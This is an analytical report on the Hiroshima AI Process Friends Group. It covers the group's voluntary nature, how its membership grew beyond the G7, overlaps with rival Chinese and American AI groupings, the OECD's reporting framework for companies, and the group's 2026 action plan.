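# The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and its reach beyond the G7

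## What the Friends Group is and what joining it commits a government to

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is a voluntary group of governments that have declared support for the G7's 2023 work on rules for advanced artificial intelligence. Japan launched it in Paris on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, and by March 2026 it had 66.

The G7, or Group of Seven, consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It cannot make law. Its members agree on statements, and each then decides whether to act on them at home. The presidency rotates every year, and Japan held it in 2023.

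At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made generative AI widely known, G7 leaders told their ministers to start a joint discussion of the technology by the end of the year. This discussion became the Hiroshima AI Process. *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), a briefing paper from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the suggested topics as governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The leaders also wanted ministers to work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies whose AI principles date from 2019.

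### The two texts

The G7 (2023) leaders' statement of 30 October welcomed two documents from the Hiroshima AI Process. The Guiding Principles are an eleven-point list for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The Code of Conduct builds on that list with eleven voluntary actions. In December, G7 ministers added principles for everyone who handles AI, including users. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) explains that the ministers combined all of this with an OECD report and joint projects in a "Comprehensive Policy Framework".

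The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists specific actions for developers. Under the first, they should look for risks and reduce them throughout a system's life, using both their own testers and independent outsiders. The methods include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The listed risks include help with biological or nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves. Under the third action, developers should publish what each significant new release can do, where it fails and what the red-teaming found. Under the seventh, they should develop watermarks or similar techniques, where technically feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content.

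Nearly every sentence in the code has "organizations" as its subject. The code mentions states only in passing. It restates their existing human rights obligations, includes a promise by the G7 governments to work on monitoring tools, and otherwise leaves states free to implement the actions in their own ways. A government cannot comply with the third action, for example, unless it builds advanced AI itself, but it can encourage or compel companies under its jurisdiction to comply.

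The texts had to accommodate two approaches within the G7. The European Union was finishing a binding AI law that covers all industries, while the United States relied heavily on voluntary promises from leading developers. A voluntary code was compatible with both because it neither required a law nor prevented one. American developers had reason to like this. One of them, Inflection AI, praised the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI* for building on the commitments companies had made at the White House in July 2023 and extending them beyond the United States.

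The next step was to take the texts outside the G7. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers set out how in an annex to their declaration, *広島 AI プロセスの成果の前進*. They welcomed efforts to promote the dissemination, adoption and application of the principles and the code among partner countries and organisations, including developing and emerging economies. "Adoption" and "application" are strong words, and Japan used weaker ones seven weeks later.

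### Twenty minutes in Paris

According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2024), Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the launch of the Friends Group at a side event during the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. He linked it to two other Japanese projects: a centre in Tokyo for expert work on AI and support for technology that verifies where online content comes from.

Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, promised the organisation's continued help. Two officials from countries outside the G7 then spoke for the new members. Alejandro Encinas Nájera, Mexico's undersecretary of foreign trade, and Grace Fu, Singapore's minister for sustainability and trade relations, praised the process and said they were willing to take an active part in the group's efforts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined online to thank Kishida and said he hoped the group would go further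 with participation from the Global South, a loose term for the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

This is the host's own summary, so its warm tone is less informative than its omissions. The ministry lists the 49 participants but mentions no signing or joint declaration. GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the “dark side” of AI*, a news item from the same week, reported that the 49 had "signed on to the agreement", including the principles and code, but the official record shows no agreement to sign.

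### Supporting a spirit

Kishida (2024) gave the official definition in the English text of *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, calling the group "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". Japanese ministries have repeated the phrase, with small changes, ever since.

A government can back an international text with different levels of commitment. Supporting its spirit means agreeing with the aim. Endorsing it means accepting the actual wording, as the G7 leaders did in October 2023. Promising to apply it goes further, because others can later check whether the government has done so. Being legally bound requires a treaty or a statute, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which binds the states that ratify it.

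By the published definition, members of the Friends Group have done the least demanding of these things, though they may have done more. In his next sentence in Paris, Kishida said that, together with the members, "we will work to implement" the principles and the code. This sounds like a weak promise to apply them, because one prime minister made it on behalf of 48 other participants and because working to implement something only means aiming to do it. The principles and the code are also addressed to developers. The most natural reading is that the governments share a political intention to get companies to follow the code, and that each is free to decide how, or how hard, it tries.

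Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has publicly described the framework as a voluntary set of principles, consistent with Australia's existing approach to AI and with other global principles it already supported. If that is right, joining did not require Australia to change its policy.

Official descriptions have since moved towards the stronger meaning. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, on a gathering in Tokyo in February 2025, describes companies and other partners as helping member governments to "deepen, share and implement" the process's ideas. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *AI Diplomacy* presents implementation of the guidelines and the code as already spreading across the Global South. But the foreign ministry still defines members as those who endorse the spirit of the process, so a longer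 list of members is not evidence that implementation is spreading.

### Who runs it, and who checks

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications keeps the membership list, which is about the closest thing the group has to a founding document. The ministry's *Supporters* (2025) consists of the one-sentence definition and the members' names, and mentions no charter or accession procedure. The group must distinguish members from non-members somehow, since Brazil attended the March 2026 meeting as an observer, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026). How a country becomes a member is not public. An unpublished procedure may exist, but outsiders could not hold a member to it.

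No separate secretariat appears in the official accounts. The ministry does that work, announcing new members and hosting the in-person meetings in Tokyo, the second of them with the OECD and the World Bank. The group's chair, Yoichi Iida, is an adviser at the same ministry. His slide presentation *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況* (Iida, 2025) describes the group's activity as meetings for "information sharing and view exchanges on AI governance policy", along with work with industry and academia. Neither the presentation nor the ministry's account of the 2026 meeting describes any review of what member governments do. The action plan from that meeting is voluntary. The OECD runs a reporting scheme, but it is for organisations that apply the code.

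The companies and international bodies that support the group as partners take on no obligations, financial or otherwise, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025). The paper has no similar statement about governments, but it seems safe to infer from the word "voluntary" and the absence of any published terms that they have no obligations either.

The United States reversed much of its AI policy without its membership coming into question, which shows how little membership constrains a government. It was among the first 49 members, under President Biden. The Trump administration then repealed Biden's executive order on AI. In September 2025, by Iida's account, opposition from the United States and others stopped G20 ministers from issuing a joint declaration on the digital economy. A month later, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications'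 *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) still listed the United States. Remaining a member was not necessarily inconsistent, as the G7 leaders had spoken well of the Hiroshima AI Process again that June.

### Is voluntary good enough?

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American nonprofit and one of the Friends Group's partners, sent the G7 leaders a statement on 2 June 2025, ahead of their summit in Canada. In the passages quoted in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, the nonprofit's president, Merve Hickok, and its founder, Marc Rotenberg, credited the process with "critical progress" and welcomed the first reports from companies. But they objected, "Voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". They asked the leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, ratify the Council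 of Europe convention, ban outright any AI that violates human rights, and create a duty to shut down systems that escape human control.

The argument for the voluntary design is that it lets states with very different laws take part. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper on Japan's strategy from a Washington think tank, attributes the design to Japan's realistic view of its own influence. Japan cannot set standards through market power, as the United States can, or through global standardisation, as the European Union can, so it looks for core principles that everyone can accept and does not try to change American or European rules. A code that required binding regulation would also have been awkward for Japan, whose AI law of May 2025 contains no new regulations or penalties. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the code with AI regulation across the G7 and found them highly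 compatible, which is some evidence that the founders, at least, share core principles.

It explains well why so many governments could join, but it does much less to meet CAIDP's complaint, which is about whether anyone is protected. Habuka and Socol de la Osa concede that soft law, meaning principles and codes that no court or regulator enforces, comes with no guarantee that anyone will follow it. CSIS suggests that soft law may work in Japan because most Japanese companies accept such norms as part of how business and government deal with each other. Other members of the Friends Group may lack this habit of compliance, so the Japanese model may not work as well there. Even in Japan, guidelines often fail to reach smaller firms, and malicious actors ignore them.

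The two positions are also fairly close. The G7 wrote in the code that organisations should follow it while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches, including regulation. This wording implies that the code is a temporary measure, to be followed by the kind of approach CAIDP was asking for.

### Bridge-weaving or high-level principles

Ayako Takemi of the University of Tokyo, writing in the *Journal of Digital Media & Policy*, calls Japan's strategy "bridge-weaving diplomacy". Japan first worked with the other G7 members towards a consensus that left room for their different approaches. It then set about extending that consensus through the Friends Group and Japan's own dealings with other countries, notably those of Southeast Asia. Drawing on official sources, interviews and the events of 2023 to 2025, Takemi argues that this strategy helped to limit the fragmentation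 of AI rules and gave more legitimacy to a model built on human rights and the rule of law.

In a 2026 talk abstract, *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, Takemi concedes that summit declarations alone rarely produce lasting cooperation, and argues that the foundations in this case were "cultivated rather than declared". Questionnaires, consultations, meetings and company reports, on this account, gave the participants a shared vocabulary and comparable practices. Takemi discloses advisory work for Japan's government, which probably helps with access but is a reason for some caution about the conclusions. Most of the evidence in the abstract is also about process, such as who met, for how long and what they discussed. A shared vocabulary is useful, but governments can have one and still regulate as they would have anyway.

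David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected much less. He told GZERO Media in the week of the launch that Japan wanted to influence how other countries regulate AI, but that its approach would be to "nudge countries, not judge countries". He thought the process would struggle to produce anything beyond "statements of high-level principles with limited value". That forecast, made before the group had met in person, undersells the code. It has held up well on the group's design, since nobody has published any means of judging a member.

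Takemi and Boling both describe a Japan that persuades rather than compels, but they disagree about whether this persuasion achieves anything. Boling's forecast is wrong if the group led governments outside the G7 to do something they would not otherwise have done, and a change in national law would be the clearest example. Takemi's account could hold without new laws, but it requires Japan to have brought in countries that did not already share the G7's approach. Many of the group's first 49 members belonged to the OECD and had signed up to its AI principles years before.

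## Which countries joined and how many were new to the process

Many of the Friends Group's 66 members already had good reason to agree with the G7. One measure of the group's breadth is the number of governments that Japan had to win over, counted as those outside the G7, the European Union and the OECD.

The Friends Group launched with 49 participants, according to the list that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on 2 May 2024: the seven G7 states, the EU itself and 41 other countries. Of the 41, 24 were the remaining EU members. Ten more belonged to the OECD: Australia, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Türkiye. The other seven were outside the G7, the EU and the OECD: Argentina, India, Laos, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. CFISS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a repost of an analysis by Habuka and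 Socol de la Osa, correctly described the first participants as primarily OECD members, since 36 of the 49 belonged to the OECD.

Four of the seven also had earlier ties to the OECD's AI principles. Argentina accepted them in 2019, and India, Serbia and Singapore already belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, an international network of governments and experts that took the principles as its starting point. Laos, Thailand and the UAE look like the clearest cases of newcomers brought in by the launch.

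### Growth after the launch

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced six later members on its *News & Updates* page: Kenya on 14 May 2024, Brunei and Nigeria on 30 May, Israel on 9 June, Cambodia on 6 September and Viet Nam on 2 December. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joined between the February 2025 meeting and late October, when the ministry counted 57 countries and one region, the EU. Of these nine countries, only Israel belonged to the OECD. Eight more governments then joined in less than five months.

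| Date | Members | Outside the G7, EU and OECD | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | 7 | 14% |
| December 2024 | 55 | 12 | 22% |
| October 2025 | 58 | 15 | 26% |
| March 2026 | 66 | 22 or 23 | about a third |

The last row does not depend on knowing which eight countries joined last, because every EU member and every OECD member except Switzerland had joined by October 2025. At most one of the eight could therefore have belonged to either group. If no country has left, the number of members from outside both groups has roughly tripled since the launch. This is the best evidence that the Friends Group has expanded beyond the G7's usual partners, although they still make up about two thirds of it.

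### The last eight

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications does not name the newcomers in its account of the March 2026 meeting, but Peru and Switzerland must be among them. The ministry counted 34 members and one observer, Brazil, which together account for all 35 countries and regions it reported as attending. Ministers from both Peru and Switzerland were there.

The same reasoning applies to the Philippines. Japan's foreign ministry reports in *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026) that officials from the Philippines and six other countries took part in the meeting, and it labels only Brazil an observer.

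Kazakhstan has probably joined too. *Japan's Minister of Communications Welcomes Kazakhstan's Participation in the Hiroshima AI Process*, from the Government of Kazakhstan, describes a meeting where Kazakhstan's ambassador and the minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, discussed the country's participation in the Friends Group's activities. The account is undated but must be from the months before October 2026, so Kazakhstan may have joined after the March count.

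It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan fill the remaining places. With Kazakhstan, Peru, Switzerland and the Philippines, they would make exactly eight, and all five Central Asian states agreed an AI partnership with Japan on 20 December 2025. The partnership does not make them members, though. The foreign ministry's summary, *Central Asia-Japan Partnership for AI Cooperation*, includes a promise to "strengthen cooperation through the Hiroshima AI Process", which a government could do from outside the group. In the *Tokyo Declaration of the Summit of the "Central Asia plus Japan" Dialogue* (2025), the six leaders welcomed the partnership without mentioning the process. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) also did not mention the Friends Group in its report on a visit by AI officials from all five countries that February.

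The partnership is more useful as evidence of what Japan wanted. In a Japanese-language outline from December 2025, Japan's foreign, communications and economy ministries stressed that Central Asia lies between China, Russia, Iran and Afghanistan and that other countries value it for energy and minerals. They expected AI cooperation to open new markets for Japanese companies and help Japan share in the region's growth. The outline also covers help with national AI strategies and legislation, so governance was part of the offer. But the partnership also involved trade and geopolitics, so a government could want it without caring much about the G7's code.

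### Who is missing

Eight of the fifteen outsiders on the October 2025 list belonged to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN): Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. With the Philippines, the Friends Group would include all of ASEAN except Myanmar and Timor-Leste. Japan has long treated Southeast Asia as a diplomatic priority, and it launched a separate AI initiative with ASEAN three days before the communications ministry published the list.

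The group had few members in other regions. Only three of Africa's 54 countries (Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria) belonged to it. India was the only member from South Asia, and the UAE was the only Gulf monarchy. No Caribbean or Pacific island countries had joined. All five Latin American members had joined at the launch, and four of them belonged to the OECD.

The list also lacked five of the 19 countries in the G20, the forum of large economies: Brazil, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The absence of China and Russia is unsurprising, since the group grew out of the G7. Brazil's absence is harder to explain, because it accepted the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and so had no obvious objection to the substance of the process.

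Brazil attended the Friends Group meeting in March 2026 as an observer, but this may not have been a step towards joining. Its AI officials were in Tokyo on the foreign ministry's visit programme, a week mostly of trips to laboratories and meetings with Japanese start-ups that also included the Friends Group meeting. Four months later, Brazil became a founding signatory of China's new AI organisation.

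### The same countries in rival groups

At least six Friends Group members also signed the agreement to set up a China-led AI body, which suggests that joining the group did not mean siding with the G7 on AI. The agreement, signed by 29 countries on 16 July 2026, was to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, named 28 of the signatories. The five from ASEAN were Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. All of these except Myanmar were in the Friends Group, as were two other signatories, Kenya and Serbia.

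Six of the Friends Group's 58 members in October 2025 were also among Starr's signatories, none of which belong to the G7, the EU or the OECD. Those six made up 40% of the Friends Group's members from outside these three bodies.

The overlap could be slightly larger, since reports differ on the 29th country. AsiaOne counted ten African and twelve Asian signatories, whereas Starr's article lists ten African and eleven Asian ones, so the missing country should be Asian. Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions both Qatar and Egypt as signatories. Qatar is Asian and would fit, but Egypt, a Friends Group member, would be an eleventh African signatory, so its signature is doubtful. If the rest of Central Asia did join the Friends Group, the overlap would also grow, because Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan all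 signed in Shanghai. The Government of Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan Becomes a Founding Member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) confirms that country's signature.

The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure semiconductor and AI supply chains. Of the 24 members that Starr lists, 19 were in the Friends Group by October 2025. Most members are rich allies of the United States, but Argentina, India, Singapore and the UAE also belong.

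Of the fifteen outsiders, six signed up to China's organisation, four joined the American group, and five (Brunei, Egypt, Nigeria, Thailand and Viet Nam) did neither, if Egypt's signature is left aside. None did both. The Friends Group therefore includes governments that have taken different sides elsewhere, which is unusual and may help keep them talking. Membership is also a poor guide to which side a government is on.

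Kazakhstan went further than any of the fifteen. It joined Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It is probably also in the Friends Group, which would make it a member of all three.

### Costless, or deliberate?

These overlaps may arise because governments give up nothing by joining. They also gain some recognition straight away. On the day the UAE joined, its AI minister, Omar Sultan AlOlama, pointed out on X that it was the only Arab country in the group, alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and others. In the post, which Arab News Japan quoted, he also talked about the UAE's innovation and leadership. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave a more modest reason in *Australia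 joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, saying the group would help bring diverse Indo-Pacific voices into the discussion.

Other international texts on AI show that many countries can back a statement when it asks little of them. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan notes that 123 countries co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and 145 co-sponsored another, on building AI capacity, that July. The United States drafted the first and China the second, and the G7 countries and China co-sponsored both. Pax Silica shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its joint statement on AI had been signed by 35 countries when *AI security* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, put its membership at 24.

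The Friends Group's action plan for 2026 also fits this explanation. It names only four governments as project leaders: Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Companies, nonprofits and international bodies lead most of the other projects.

But Brazil only observed, and South Africa and Saudi Arabia stayed out, which would be hard to explain if joining had no drawbacks at all. Japan may never have invited them. Otherwise, they must have seen some political meaning in joining, or too little benefit to bother.

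The Southeast Asian members are also more engaged than this explanation implies. Only nine countries, including Japan, sent ministers to the March 2026 meeting. Four of them were Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia, the only ASEAN members of the Friends Group to sign the WAICO agreement in July. A government that saw membership as status without obligations could have sent an embassy official instead.

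Their behaviour makes more sense as a deliberate effort to keep ties with every side. Starr reports that Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, called the Chinese group, WAICO, "not necessarily at odds" with the American one, Pax Silica, and said the two had different orientations and priorities. Another Indonesian official, Angga Raka Prabowo, described WAICO as part of "equitable technology transfer", which suggests that Indonesia joined for practical help as well as for a say in the rules.

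China, the United States and Japan are all offering other countries help with AI. China has promised 5,000 training places over five years and plans AI centres in Southeast Asia, Africa and other regions. The United States, through Pax Silica, has offered Panama $50 million for an AI logistics platform. Japan offers training, development projects and introductions to its companies. Kazakhstan's ambassador promoted his country's technology centres at the meeting with Hayashi, who suggested working together on training and on AI models in national languages.

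The two explanations probably apply to different members. For most of the 43 insiders on the October 2025 list, joining repeated commitments they had already made, so the low burden is enough to explain why they joined. For the outsiders, especially those in Southeast Asia, a deliberate policy of dealing with everyone is a better explanation, though that policy works only because the Friends Group requires so little of its members. A government that wants Japanese training, Chinese technology and access to American chips can join all the relevant groups without deciding whose rules it prefers.

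## What members and companies have done since the launch

Governments took on no specific obligations when they joined the Friends Group, but Japan's stated aims offer a way to judge what they have done through it. In a March 2025 paper, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said it wanted closer cooperation with countries beyond the G7, and training to help developing countries understand AI policy and the Hiroshima AI Process. It also wanted AI developers in each country to take part in the Reporting Framework, an OECD questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they apply the Code of Conduct. The ministry hoped this would make the code effective in practice.

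Japan has done best at bringing governments together and worst at getting reports from organisations outside the G7 and Europe.

### Two meetings in Tokyo

About 40 of the 55 countries and regions then in the group sent senior officials to its first in-person meeting, on 27 and 28 February 2025. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the officials presented their AI policies and discussed what they expected from global governance.

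Japan also used the meeting to launch the Partners' Community, a voluntary group of companies and other organisations that support the Friends Group. One of its main purposes is to bring more developers into the Reporting Framework. Twelve of the 16 founders were companies, all of them Japanese or American.

The second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026, drew 190 participants. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 34 of the 66 members in attendance. The group had grown, but the share of members attending had fallen to about half. The delegations were more senior, with ministers from nine countries including Japan. The programme also left more time for discussion, with about three hours of talks in four separate rooms on the second day. Attendance was higher among the partners, with 32 of 38 organisations taking part, probably helped by the fact that many have offices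 in Tokyo.

Some of the business in Tokyo was bilateral and brought a country outside the G7 into closer cooperation with Japan in particular. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications reports that its minister, Chea Vandeth, gave a keynote speech and then met his Japanese counterpart to review progress under a memorandum the two sides had signed in January. They discussed digital infrastructure, cybersecurity and training as well as AI.

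Both groups have kept growing. In *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 春夏冬 (2026) counted 70 Friends Group members in August 2026 and 52 partners in October. In a February 2026 update, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications named the Philippines, Senegal and Peru as new members. Those three and Switzerland are four of the eight governments that joined between October 2025 and March 2026. That leaves only four others, so the five Central Asian states cannot all have been members by the second meeting.

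### How an organisation reports

The original version of the Reporting Framework opened in February 2025. Participating organisations answered 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk assessment, security, transparency, internal governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. Answers could be any length, and organisations had to attest that they were accurate to the best of their knowledge.

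The OECD's staff then checked that the organisation was in an eligible country, that it had answered every question and that its links worked. They did not check whether the answers were true. If the report passed, the OECD published it in full and listed the organisation under a Hiroshima AI Process brand. The OECD described the brand as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. Organisations had to report again every year. The OECD could remove one that missed a year or gave inaccurate information, but an outsider would probably have to find the inaccuracy.

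Organisations were eligible only if they were based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had formally accepted the OECD's AI principles. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that this rule excluded organisations in 13 of the Friends Group's member countries. Three of these are in the EU and may qualify through the EU's acceptance of the principles. The other ten are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam.

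Those ten made up two thirds of the group's members from outside the G7, the EU and the OECD in October 2025. Japan had persuaded their governments to support the process, but their companies could not take part in its main practical exercise, the reporting framework. Access could have been a concrete benefit of joining the group, and it would have taken little effort to provide, since the OECD does not vouch for the content of the reports. Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the framework to every member of the Friends Group.

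It is unclear whether the OECD has opened the reporting framework to participants from more countries. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still limited the trial of a new version to participants from certain countries. When the OECD launched that version in May 2026, it emphasised access for smaller firms and for companies that use AI systems built by others, and did not mention additional countries.

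### The first 25 reports

By 1 May 2026, 25 organisations had reported. Nine were Japanese and seven American, according to a list from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Canada and Germany had two each, Denmark had one, and another organisation, MGOIT, is from Romania. The United Kingdom, France and Italy, all G7 members, had none.

Only three reporting organizations were based outside the G7 and the EU: the Israeli language model developer AI21, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, and the Indian IT company Infosys. Israel and South Korea belong to the OECD, and India was already in the Global Partnership on AI, so all three would have been eligible to report even without the Friends Group.

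Infosys is the best example of a company that the process has attracted from beyond its usual circle. It joined the Partners' Community and filed its report in the same winter. In February 2026 it co-hosted an event about the framework in New Delhi with the OECD and Japan's communications ministry, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. But one large multinational is a small result for a group with so many members in Asia.

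All twelve companies that founded the Partners' Community had reported by May 2026. This is a good record, but most of them are large technology companies with governance teams and published policies. They might well have reported anyway.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 reports, found that some developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which a model's abilities trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had made much progress with watermarks or other technical ways to trace content. Several participants also said that preparing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is the most direct evidence that the framework changed anything inside a company, although the companies reported it themselves.

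Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found the reports informative but general and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test results that would show whether it worked. Some leading developers, which face the most public scrutiny, gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to their own policy documents. These weaknesses were partly due to the questions, many of which covered only whether an organisation did something.

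The format also made reports hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and some described only company-wide policies while others also gave details of specific models. Participants told the OECD that they strongly opposed any ranking, which they thought would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that admits to a weakness could score below one that hides it. But if readers cannot compare reports at all, a careful company gains little by writing a good one. More precise questions would make reports easier to compare without ranking companies.

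The framework is also not well known. About half of the people surveyed had heard of it but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and other professional channels, so awareness among companies generally is probably lower. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had filed a report. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which filed reports, so the study's criticisms are more persuasive than its praise of the framework as a significant advance.

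### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency (OECD, 2026). It replaced the long written answers with a mix of multiple choice and text, and introduced separate questions for companies that build models and for those that build applications or use AI systems. It also covers AI agents. During the trial, the OECD estimated that a report would take three to four hours. These changes address several complaints about the first version, but under the OECD's trial rules the substance of reports still went unchecked.

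The Japanese ministry counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use the new version when it opened. According to 春夏冬, the OECD had published 31 reports by 2 October, a month after the cut-off date for its next review. That was already more than the first version attracted in over a year. Seven of the 31 were from Japanese companies, compared with nine of the 25 in May, so the growth came from outside Japan.

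Much of the new participation may have come from France. The OECD's list of pledges includes many French organisations, including the AI developer Mistral AI, the consultancy Capgemini and the Paris transport operator RATP. No French organisation had reported under the first version of the reporting framework. If these pledges led to reports, France, as holder of the G7 presidency, did more for participation in a few months than the Friends Group had in two years. Infosys and Fayston pledged to report again, but AI21 was not on the list. The OECD has begun to analyse the new reports in a series of articles, starting with *Inside AI risk management*.

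### The Action Plan

At the end of its March 2026 meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group announced a plan of voluntary projects for the following year. Japan's communications ministry presented the plan as the outcome of two days of discussion, but *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, an overview the ministry prepared before the closing ceremony, already lists projects and their leaders. Preparing a text in advance is normal in diplomacy, but the early list suggests that the plan is mainly a collection of offers from individual organisations and that the 66 governments did not negotiate much of it.

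The annex, where participants describe their projects, supports this reading. Only two of its 20 entries come from governments, Singapore's and Thailand's, and another comes from Japan's aid agency. Egypt also leads a project but has no entry.

Many of the remaining entries describe work that was already under way. Anthropic lists its website of safety documents, Google lists its model cards, and the software company Autodesk lists its free tools for students. The United Nations Development Programme lists a goal of mobilising $10 billion and unlocking 40 million jobs by 2035, which does not depend on the Friends Group. Listing these programmes in one document may help officials find them, but it does not show that they resulted from the process.

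On a generous count, about half the entries include plans for something new. SaferAI, a European nonprofit, planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced AI. Adobe proposed a seminar on technology that records where digital content comes from. Fayston said it would compare the Reporting Framework with how schools govern themselves. Few of these projects involve governments working together, and the main exceptions are in Southeast Asia.

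### Matching the code with ASEAN's guide

The most promising project compares the Code of Conduct with the expanded version of ASEAN's voluntary guide to AI governance. Singapore and Japan lead the work through an ASEAN working group that Singapore chairs.

A comparison of this kind usually involves checking whether each provision in one text has an equivalent in the other. Under the code, for example, developers should publish what a new system can do and where it fails. If ASEAN's guide includes the same recommendation, a Malaysian developer could prepare one document that satisfies both. If the guide recommends less, the developer would know what to add to meet the code.

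Comparing the ASEAN guide with the Hiroshima code of conduct could matter more than another meeting. Nine of ASEAN's eleven members are in the Friends Group, and their companies have more reason to follow their own region's guide than a G7 text their governments had no part in writing. Most of these companies could not use the Reporting Framework under its original rules, so the comparison would give them another way to check their practices against the code.

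Both texts are voluntary, and finding that they agree does not make anyone follow them. Japan and ASEAN also have their own AI cooperation programme and could have compared the texts without the Friends Group. The group will deserve more credit if members elsewhere use the results, or if the comparison leads ASEAN to revise its guide.

The World Bank announced its AI Academy at the March meeting to support Japan's goal of providing training. The bank plans to run courses in Japan for members of the group, together with the communications ministry. The courses will cover skills, infrastructure, AI in local languages and "small AI", meaning simpler systems that can run on cheap devices. They could be very useful to poorer members, but they are mostly about building and using AI, and a government could benefit from them without adopting any of the code's ideas about risk.

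Thailand's project is closer to policymaking. After a similar workshop in August 2025, its foreign ministry planned another with the OECD, Britain and Japan to test a prototype of the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, which helps governments assess their AI policies and find examples from other countries. The organisers wanted comments from Southeast Asian participants to help align the toolkit with the Hiroshima AI Process and the OECD's principles. This gives governments outside the G7 some influence over a tool they may later use, although the principles themselves were not up for discussion.

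By December 2026, participants had delivered some of what they had promised that March. The OECD had launched version 2.0 and put its policy toolkit online. CAIDP had published a page of resources on the process, which seems to be the one it proposed in the plan. It is unclear how far the ASEAN comparison, the academy and the Thai workshop had progressed. The plan gives no dates for them and runs until March 2027.

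### The G7 without its friends

The G7 governments have encouraged this work. At their meeting in Paris in May 2026, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, digital ministers praised the revised Reporting Framework and welcomed both the action plan and the expansion of the Friends Group to more developing countries. But that autumn, the G7 governments discussed the security of the most advanced AI models only with each other and the OECD.

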